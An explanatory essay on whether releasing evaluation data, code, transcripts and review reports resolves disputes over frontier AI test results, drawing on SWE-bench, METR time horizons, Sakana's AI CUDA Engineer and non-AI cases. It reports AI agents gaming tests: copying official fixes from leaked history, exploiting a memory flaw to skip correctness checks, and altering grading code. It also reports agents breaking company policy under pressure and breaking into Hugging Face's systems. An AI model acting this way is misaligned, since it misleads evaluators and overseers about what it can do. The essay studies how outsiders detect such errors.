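# Releasing the data, code and review reports behind frontier AI evaluations: does it settle disputes?

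## What an AI evaluation produces and what can be released

An AI evaluation is a scored test, run under stated conditions, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google evaluate new models before offering them to the public, and outside bodies run their own tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that a developer may add safeguards against misuse if a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, and may postpone the launch if the model lies or does things that nobody assigned to it. Because the results can affect such decisions, people often dispute them. A common remedy is for somebody other than the developer to publish the raw results, the code and the reviewers' reports, so that anyone who doubts a figure can check it. How far this helps depends on which materials are released and what the parties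 disagree about.

### From a set of tasks to a score

Suppose a team wants to know how well a new model repairs faulty software. The team writes 100 tasks, each with a broken program and an instruction to fix it. For each task, the team also writes an answer, in this case a set of hidden checks that a correct repair will pass.

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it open files and run programs, the team builds a harness (many papers call it a scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools, prompts and memory during a test. The team also chooses settings, such as a limit on how long the model may work. It usually tries several prompts and settings first, because a badly prompted model does worse than it could. Evaluators call this stage elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language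 Models* (2026) is a guide from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to do this tuning on different tasks from the ones used for the final score, and to record the settings they tried and discarded.

A model's output varies by chance, so the team has the model attempt each task five times, for a total of 500 runs. Each run produces a transcript, or log, which records step by step what the model received, wrote and did. A grader then scores the outcome. In this test, the grader is a short program that applies the hidden checks. For open-ended answers, it is often a second language model that follows written scoring rules and produces its own logs. The scores go into the per-run data, a table in which each row gives the score and settings for one attempt at one task.

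Analysis code, the last link, turns the 500 rows into a published figure. Suppose 360 runs passed and 20 others crashed because of a fault in the test machine. If the code counts crashes as failures, the headline score is 72%. If it leaves them out, the score is 360 out of 480, or 75%. If it counts a task as solved when at least one of the five attempts succeeded, the figure could easily be 88%. Each of these scores is valid if the team says how it was calculated. A careful team also gives a margin of uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range to expect if someone repeated the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival model that scores 87% may be no better.

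If an outsider examines any of this, they may also produce a review report, a written account of what they examined, what they found and what they could not check.

### A ladder of release

A publisher can release only the reported number, everything behind it, or something in between. The table lists these levels, each of which normally includes the ones above it.

| Rung | What comes out | What an outsider can now check |
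|---|---|---|
| Headline score | One figure, such as 72% | Whether it is in line with other published figures |
| Method description | Prose on the tasks, harness, settings and scoring rules | Whether the design suits the claim, and whether two scores are comparable |
| Per-run data with analysis code | The 500 rows and the programs that process them | Whether the figure follows from the rows, and what other counting rules would give |
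| Transcripts | The record of every run | Whether each row is right: crashes, cheating, grading mistakes |
| Everything needed to rerun the test | Tasks, answers, harness and settings, with a model to run them on | Whether a fresh test gives a similar result |

A score and a thin description can leave a reader unable to choose between conflicting results. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, recall two reports whose figures on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they knew the two teams had used different harnesses but still could not say which figure to cite, partly because the official harness had changed version in the meantime.

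A fuller description helps with comparison but does not let readers recompute the results. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of whether profession-specific instructions help models with scientific tasks, describes its sampling, scoring rules and statistics in prose but keeps the harness, grading scripts, raw outputs and transcripts private. The paper states that readers therefore cannot regenerate or audit its estimates.

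Per-run data allow reanalysis, in which someone else repeats the calculations from the same data. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of AI coding agents, comes with one row of data per run and a file that matches each headline claim to the command that reproduces it. The release also includes the code the agents delivered in two of the paper's three studies. It leaves out 43 gigabytes of logs and machine state, so readers can redo the calculations but cannot verify a good deal of what happened during the runs.

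Recalculating scores is still very useful. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) took stored results from MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, and changed only the definition of success. The pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3%. They also inspected 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models and found that none reports, alongside the headline score, how many runs failed, crashed or were missing. A reader of the invented evaluation above would need those counts to tell 72% from 75%.

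Transcripts matter because they can reveal errors that don't show in a table of results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes find the answers online, disable a failing check or come across a solution file left in the test environment. The per-run data would record a pass in each case. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion and deception among AI agents, has public code and instructions for rescoring its transcripts, but the transcripts themselves are under restricted access, which means that only approved people can see them, under conditions.

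Transcripts of the original run are useful even when others can rerun the test, because the model may act differently the second time. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, includes its transcripts for this reason. The model's output involves chance and the agent works on a live machine, so a rerun will not recover the same steps, though anyone can repeat the grading. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the provider of a commercial model can also silently attach an old model name to a new version, so whoever reruns the test may be testing a different model. Once a developer has changed or withdrawn a model, the old transcripts may be the best evidence anyone will ever have.

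Evaluators also have good reasons not to release everything. Some test questions contain hazardous material, for instance on weapons. Releasing others can lead to contamination, where test questions or answers end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. To guard against this, evaluators keep a held-out set of test items private so that no model can train on them.

### Who releases, and what "independent" means

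Most published results on a new model first appear in the developer's model report, or system card, which is released with the model. Outside reviewers, paid or unpaid, may publish separately, and some post their full reports on their own websites. Government institutes and academic groups do the same with tests they run themselves. ISED distinguishes between what an evaluator might tell the public, what it might share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what it should give the developer, who needs the details of any weakness to fix it.

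Outside review can serve its sponsors well without any publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the purposes of such review as confirming safety claims, adding methodological independence and bringing in expertise that the developer lacks. All of that can happen in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes "deep, secure access to non-public information" part of the definition of an audit. An auditor with this access sees much more than any outsider could, and therefore cannot publish all of it. The public then has the review report and must decide how far to trust the auditor.

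An independent reviewer is a person or organization that is not part of the developer. Such a reviewer may still take the developer's money, be bound by its terms of access or let it edit the review, and may be free of one of these constraints but not another. METR and Accenture both meet the definition, but both have ties to developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable models, takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power. The consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, already has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms.

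Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the inquiry covered seven questions agreed beforehand and that OpenAI could remove text or data from the document before publication. They see a trade-off across the field, where a few embedded evaluators get significant access while a much larger number of outsiders have more independence but see less. An academic group that tests a model through the ordinary public service doesn't need permission to publish, but it cannot examine the data behind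 the developer's own figures.

### Three kinds of dispute

People may dispute different things about an evaluation, and the levels of release help with some of these disputes much more than others.

A dispute about the calculation is over whether a figure follows from the data and whether the runs were valid. LLaMA-65B, an early language model from Meta, scored 63.7 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU with evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8 with other code. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to how each program worded the questions and picked the answer out of the model's output. They add that neither side published the prompts, outputs and grading inputs from which a third party could have recomputed the score. Those records would have shown where the difference came from.

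A dispute about meaning is a disagreement over whether a test measures what people say it measures. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a case from OpenAI's report on its model o3. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single right answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer, and on that one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and it published its report before SecureBio made the recommendation. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. If so, the equal scores reflected the limits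 of the test, and a full release of OpenAI's per-run data would have confirmed both scores without showing whether the two models were equally good at troubleshooting.

The third kind is a dispute about the decision, meaning what people should do given the result. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly, executives of six technology companies signed a White House document that voluntarily commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be, because the companies now have all the bargaining power. Both sides want outside evaluation but differ over who should set its terms, and it is hard to see how test results could resolve that disagreement.

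Real disputes often mix these kinds of disagreement. Someone who dislikes a decision may attack the calculation behind it, and the calculation may well contain an error. A release that settles whether the calculation is correct still leaves the disagreement about the decision unresolved.

### What developers and researchers publish now

Reed and colleagues took the closest look at developers' own reporting. They checked the chemical and biological tests in three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a checklist of what such reports should contain. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by one or more. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement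 of what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion.

These totals count the best example of each item from anywhere in the three reports, and the results for any single test were much worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The count was at most 11 of 23 for the Claude Opus 4 report and at most 5 of 19 for the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. The reports also omitted different information. On the virology test, Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores for comparison, while the other two gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

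These findings warrant some caution because the three assessors helped to write STREAM, the developers had published their reports before it existed, and some of the grading took judgement. The assessors did send their findings to the companies for comment. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report was probably less detailed. STREAM's criteria also cover only how an evaluation is described, so a report that met all of them would describe the method very well but would not let an outsider recompute any of the scores.

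Academic papers do not obviously disclose more. Moghadasi and Ghaderi took twelve well-known papers that introduced tests and scored each from 0 to 1 on how much it disclosed about what was actually run. The four papers on simple question-and-answer tests averaged 0.66, and the eight on tests of agents, which act over many steps with tools, averaged 0.38. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models or identified the test environment precisely enough for someone else to be sure of using the same one. A single auditor scored the papers in one pass, so the exact averages deserve little weight.

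*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a far larger study, covering about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that many people use). Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure in these results, 96.5% lacked at least part of the minimum information needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on output length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. The 2026 study also checked the documentation of the benchmarks themselves, which for the median benchmark covered 10.7% of the items in the study's schema.

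These figures come from a database that draws on evaluation software, public leaderboards and volunteers' contributions. It may lack settings that developers published elsewhere, so 96.5% is a better guide to what a reader finds attached to a score than to what exists. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second party's score to compare it with. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be only chance variation between runs, which the threshold does not account for.

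## How outsiders use released material to find errors

An outsider with the material behind a published score can recompute it from the per-run data, read the transcripts to see how the model got each pass, or rerun the test. These checks catch different errors, so an evaluation may pass one and fail another.

### Recomputing the figure

The best-known case of recomputing comes from economics. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) that rich countries with public debt above 90% of national output had average growth of −0.1% a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the 90% figure when they argued for cutting public spending to reduce debt. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the averages for a class and failed. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet when he asked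 for it. In April 2013, Herndon and two of his teachers, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, reported in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* that the average should have been 2.2%.

A formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet included only 15 of the 20 countries. This famous error lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. The rest of the gap came from their choices to leave out several post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and to give every country the same weight however long its debt had stayed above the threshold. A single year in New Zealand, when output fell by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as 19 years in Britain with average growth of 2.4%.

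Reinhart and Rogoff quickly admitted the formula error. They defended the weighting, said they had not finished checking the data for the missing years when they wrote the paper, and pointed out that growth was still lower above the debt threshold than below it. The spreadsheet was enough to settle whether the formula was wrong, but not how to weight the countries or whether high debt slows growth or slow growth pushes up debt. The argument over austerity continued because austerity's supporters had other reasons for their view.

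Outsiders can recompute scores on some AI tests by adding up the published results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* page provides 67,000 results, one for each of 134 AI systems on each of the test's 500 software-repair tasks. Recomputing catches arithmetic errors, missing rows and counting rules that inflate a model's score. But it can't show whether each result is valid, so it would miss an agent that passed a task by copying the answer.

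### Reading the transcripts

SWE-bench itself made such copying possible. Each task consists of a bug report from a real software project and a copy of the project's code from before the bug was fixed. The copy came with the project's change history. SWE-bench used code to hide all later changes, including the fix, but that code missed some of them. An agent that asked for the complete history could find the official fix and copy it.

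In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, Felix Kreuk and colleagues reported the problem on the benchmark's public issue page, with transcripts of agents doing this. In one transcript, the model wrote that a later version of the software had already fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix. The benchmark had been public for almost two years by then. Teams that submit results to its leaderboard also provide outputs and execution logs, according to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), so outsiders had plenty of material to search.

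Members of the SWE-bench team replied that they had read many transcripts and not noticed the fault, probably because only recent models exploited it. They repaired the test environment and estimated that the fault had affected a tiny fraction of runs. Nobody could confirm the estimate at the time. The people who reported the fault had searched only briefly and had no automatic way to check the stored transcripts, so there was no corrected score to compare with the old ones.

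In November, one maintainer ran a wider search (SWE-bench, 2025). The maintainer spent a day on a script that compared repairs submitted to the leaderboard with the official ones. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of repairs matched the official version exactly, but in one submission, Honeycomb, 78.7% did. Its file contained 2,236 repairs instead of 500, and only 16 of the 500 that counted towards its score matched. The maintainer concluded that someone had uploaded the wrong file and that the score was not suspicious. The extra repairs probably included official solutions by accident. A script like this would miss an agent that read the official repair and reworded it.

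Repairing a test helps only the people who use the repaired version. In January 2026, the makers of IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of much larger competitors, and published their transcripts. Within days, a developer who posts as Xeophon pointed out that the test environment still contained the code's later history and that the model had been reading fixes from it, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. The makers had used an outdated copy of the environment. They repeated the test with the official one and published a corrected score of 76.2%, according to aicybr's blog review of the model, *IQuest-Coder-V1*.

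That drop of 5.2 points moved IQuest-Coder-V1 from above three competing models to below them. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% and GPT-5.1 at 76.3%. The report's passage on SWE-bench gives the corrected score of 76.2% without mentioning the earlier figure, so someone who reads only that passage would not learn of the correction.

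In all these cases, somebody happened to look, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026) that evaluators should study transcripts routinely. They collect cases in which doing so showed that a score was wrong. Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to hacking exercises on blogs or altered the grading code so that it reported success. Others were too low, as on one set of METR's tasks, where a scoring bug had understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

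The paper's own experiment uses τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent works as an airline's customer-service clerk and must follow a written company policy, while a second model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues took results from 13 models and looked for tasks that almost all of them failed, especially tasks on which the more capable models did relatively badly. Two language models compared the transcripts with the answer key, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys required a cancellation that the company policy forbade, and in one task the tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price. When the researchers left out the faulty tasks, the share of tasks that an agent completes five times out of five, averaged across the models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

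The doubling is less dramatic than it seems, because the models had almost never solved the faulty tasks, and removing that half of the test nearly doubles the average by arithmetic alone. Removing 25 valid but very hard tasks would have had the same effect. The result therefore depends on whether these tasks were faulty, and the checkers did not fully agree about that. A team at Amazon had earlier flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are also on the researchers' list. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Any two of the four lists match on 70% to 82% of the tasks. Still, two groups of people working separately each found fault with about half of the test, which is good evidence that it had serious problems.

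The transcripts also showed behaviour that the score did not capture. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but on 13 tasks where the customer pressed for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo gave in and broke company policy about four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Kirgis and colleagues say the practice is rare because doing it well takes a lot of time and money, and evaluators face few consequences for skipping it. Tools also store transcripts in different formats. Findings are scattered across papers, blogs and social media, and Kirgis and colleagues found the Amazon team's work only after finishing their own. Developers may refuse to release transcripts because they fear contamination or want to protect trade secrets and users' privacy.

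Sceptics also object that language models must do most of the reading and make mistakes too, so an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from extra test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, and that reading a few transcripts closely is more useful than additional runs. That seems plausible, but anyone who had relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks. Several of the authors also work for organisations that build transcript-reading tools, including the one used in this experiment, so they have an interest in the practice spreading.

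If transcripts stay private, only their owner can check them for problems. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three similar but less serious incidents across six runs. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months, and no outsider could have found it.

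Reading even complete transcripts often won't reveal contamination, because a model that reproduces an answer from its training data may write much the same thing as one that works the answer out.

### Running the test again

Outsiders who rerun a test do not have to trust the publisher's records. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on Nvidia's chips. The system translates and optimises code written in PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the PyTorch originals (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

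Sakana had released the kernels, and readers ran them on their own machines. One reader measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code. He added that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the team stop and think.

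The paper is dated 20 February, and Sakana published a postmortem the next day. The company admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let a kernel skip the check that its output was correct, and that the system had found other ways to cheat the tasks. In its statement, reproduced in a page of notes called *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked the reader who had tested the kernels, apologized and promised revised results. It had also tightened the evaluation code. This was about as fast and complete as corrections get, and it happened because outsiders had both the kernels and the code that scored them. With only the table of speeds, they would have had no reason to suspect that some of the fastest kernels had skipped the check.

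A rerun can also confirm a claim. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and compared its results with the developers' reported scores. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. For Grok 4, the reported score was 87.5% and Epoch's was 87.0%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral's model scored 2.7 points higher in Epoch's run than in the published result. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

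The comparison is reassuring, but it would not detect a small exaggeration. Epoch's own measurements had standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a reported score would have to differ from Epoch's by roughly 4 to 6 points to be flagged. The comparison also covers only one test and, for each developer, only the best model that Epoch had run. Mistral had published no score of its own, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. If a developer had trained its model on the test questions, both scores would be too high by a similar amount, and the comparison would not reveal the problem.

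A rerun that disagrees with the published score is also hard to interpret. The Decoder describes another analysis by Epoch, in which the same model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. The company that hosts a model can affect the score even more. GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, partly because of cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings. An outsider whose rerun comes out ten points lower therefore needs the original settings, and preferably the transcripts, to tell whether the publisher made a mistake.

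Outsiders can look for errors by changing a test's conditions and comparing the scores. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it removes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access, so that a model cannot look up the human solution. Cursor, which sells AI coding software, reran two related tests under similar restrictions and reports a growing gap between the strict and the ordinary scores. Cursor has its own benchmark, built on private code, and presents the gap as a reason to prefer that kind of test. But anyone with the public tasks could repeat the comparison to check Cursor's result.

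### When the authors withhold the data

A refusal to release data can also end a dispute. In May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study linking the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death among 96,032 Covid-19 patients in 671 hospitals. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose founder was one of the study's four authors. Within days, the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a large trial.

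Critics had only the published paper, but it was enough to raise doubts. Journalists noticed that the study included more Covid-19 deaths in Australia than the country had officially recorded, and more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking to see the data. The three authors from outside Surgisphere then commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere declined to share the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients, and the auditors withdrew. The three authors retracted the paper on 4 June, less than two weeks after publication, because they could no longer vouch for the data. The same day, *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper that used Surgisphere's records.

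Nobody recalculated anything, so the audit did not establish what was wrong with the records or whether they were real. It showed that none of the three could vouch for the result, which was enough for the journals. The retraction did not settle whether the drug worked, but randomised trials soon found no benefit for patients in hospital.

### How often release settles the calculation

When the fault was a plain mistake that anyone could see, releasing the material quickly brought agreement. Sakana, IQuest-Coder's makers, and Reinhart and Rogoff all conceded their errors. These cases support the claim that release settles disputes about the calculation.

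Releasing the material is less likely to settle a dispute when the correction calls for judgement. Economists could inspect every cell of the spreadsheet and still disagree about how to weight New Zealand. Four attempts to list the faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline produced four different lists. Everyone accepted that the fault in SWE-bench existed, but its effect on past scores remained a guess until somebody checked the runs.

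Outsiders can also use released data to start a new dispute about what a score means. METR (2026) took repairs from the SWE-bench runs that Epoch had published, along with the original human solutions, and paid software maintainers to review them. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the AI repairs that had passed the test would not have been accepted into the real projects, often because of poor code quality or a failure to follow the project's standards. Epoch's scores were still correct by the rules of the test, but METR's finding raised doubts about how well a pass measures the usefulness of a repair.

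The cases in this section are also a biased sample. A check that overturns a striking claim gets news coverage, but someone who recomputes a score and finds it correct will usually tell nobody. The Honeycomb check and the GPQA comparison are public because organisations that test models professionally chose to write them up. Evaluators also find some errors without outside help. METR has corrected its own time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, and Epoch has corrected faulty problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that it keeps mostly private.

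The known cases exclude errors that nobody has found, and there may be many. The gap in SWE-bench, one of the most closely watched AI tests, lasted almost two years while experts were reading its transcripts. Most tests get far less attention, and Reuel and colleagues rarely found a second party's score to compare with the first. The known cases therefore cannot show what share of published scores are wrong, or how often anyone examines released material.

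## Why the same released data can give different answers

Two people can calculate different scores from the same files without either making a mistake, if they differ on which runs to count or how to summarise them. METR's time horizons are a good example because the raw data and analysis code are public, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to both. Forecasters use the horizons to predict when AI will be able to complete projects that take people months, and critics have been reanalysing the files since 2025.

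### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it would complete with a given probability, measured by the time a human expert needs. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works much faster than the expert.

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. If it has no such times, a researcher estimates the length. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

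Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls with each doubling of task length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of b but not the curve.

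Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 300 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so at the 80% horizon t, b × log₂(300 / t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, where b is the slope. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings below 300 minutes, or about 60 minutes. With a slope of 0.4, it is 3.5 halvings below, or about 27 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by more than a factor of two.

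Because one curve has to fit all the tasks, failures on easy tasks also affect the estimate for hard ones. A researcher at METR showed this in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the researcher changed the data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper. The 50% horizon therefore fell to nine hours, even though the model's record had improved. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

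METR then plots the 50% horizons against the models' release dates. When it introduced the measure in March 2025, it reported that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### Objections that the shared files settled

In May 2025, abstractapplic, a contributor to METR's task collection, checked whether contamination explained the trend (*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, 2025). They first reproduced METR's main result, in which models reach a one-month 50% horizon before 2030. When they kept only the tasks that METR had labelled fully private, the date moved to mid-2039. A gap that large would have been a serious problem for METR.

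Two METR researchers replied under the post. Megan Kinniment suspected that the filter had also removed a set of tasks lasting a few seconds each, which METR had written and never published. The oldest models could complete only those tasks, so without them these models had no horizon, and the trend was based on two years of models instead of six. abstractapplic put the short tasks back, got a date of mid-2030 and corrected the post. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's paper, added that the margins of error become much wider with so few private tasks, so the corrected date is fairly weak evidence too.

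Other disputes ended the same way. One critic judged from a chart that the link between task length and success would largely vanish without the very short tasks. A reader reran METR's code without those tasks and found almost the same slope, −0.076 instead of −0.072, though the remaining tasks fitted the line much less closely. The critic accepted the result. Other critics complained that METR had never tested models in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. They corrected their post after someone pointed out that it had.

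METR also corrected a mistake in its own code, a penalty on steep slopes that made every fitted curve a little too flat. When METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. The mistake had been in the code for about a year, while outsiders were studying METR's data and methods.

### Objections that METR accepted

In 2025, the leading models had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. One critic argued that a model could gain a much longer horizon by solving one or two more of them. The critic's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the few tasks between two and four hours. METR had published the tasks' topics, so a developer could also train on similar problems,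 even without meaning to influence the result.

METR's researchers agreed that they had too few long tasks. In a note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors at METR cited the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and added that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and cannot fit its top and bottom separately.

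The same author stands by the long-run trend. Horizons grew from a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to several hours for the best models of 2025, or about thirteen doublings. A twofold error in one model's horizon is a single doubling, so it barely changes the slope of the trend.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. Progress looked faster mainly because METR had changed the tasks, although the new doubling time was within the earlier margin of error. METR concluded that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, but considered the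 new set better overall.

In a March 2026 analysis, METR tested how much its own choices affect the results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was so close to the length of the longest tasks that the data did little to constrain the curve.

| How METR calculated it | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
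| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for those errors, with a different curve (Weibull) | 6 h 49 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for those errors | 5 h 20 min |

To adjust for errors in the task lengths, the researcher added extra random error, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is rough, and the researcher warned readers not to rely on the exact figures. Most reasonable alternative analyses lowered the 50% horizons of recent models but kept them within the published confidence intervals. The researcher considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

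The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public tasks in AI research, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Contamination could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no memorised answers. The researcher thought the drop mostly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

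### Disagreements that the data cannot resolve

METR's data provide little evidence about how often models fail when they are very reliable, so estimates of that failure rate depend on the type of curve fitted to the data. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* presents the philosopher Toby Ord's proposal that an AI agent may have the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life.

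Hamilton (2026) tested whether the chance of failure stays constant during a task by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows that chance to change. The chance of failure fell as the task went on for every model, and it fell faster for people. Ord accepted the result as evidence against a constant rate.

Hamilton could not establish whether the Weibull curve is better than METR's logistic curve. Each fitted better for seven models. The two curves give nearly equal horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but at very high success rates the Weibull horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter. Someone who wants to know how long a task they can give a model with almost no risk of failure would therefore get a very different answer depending on the curve, even though both fit equally well. Hamilton estimated that it could take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart, and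 METR has 228.

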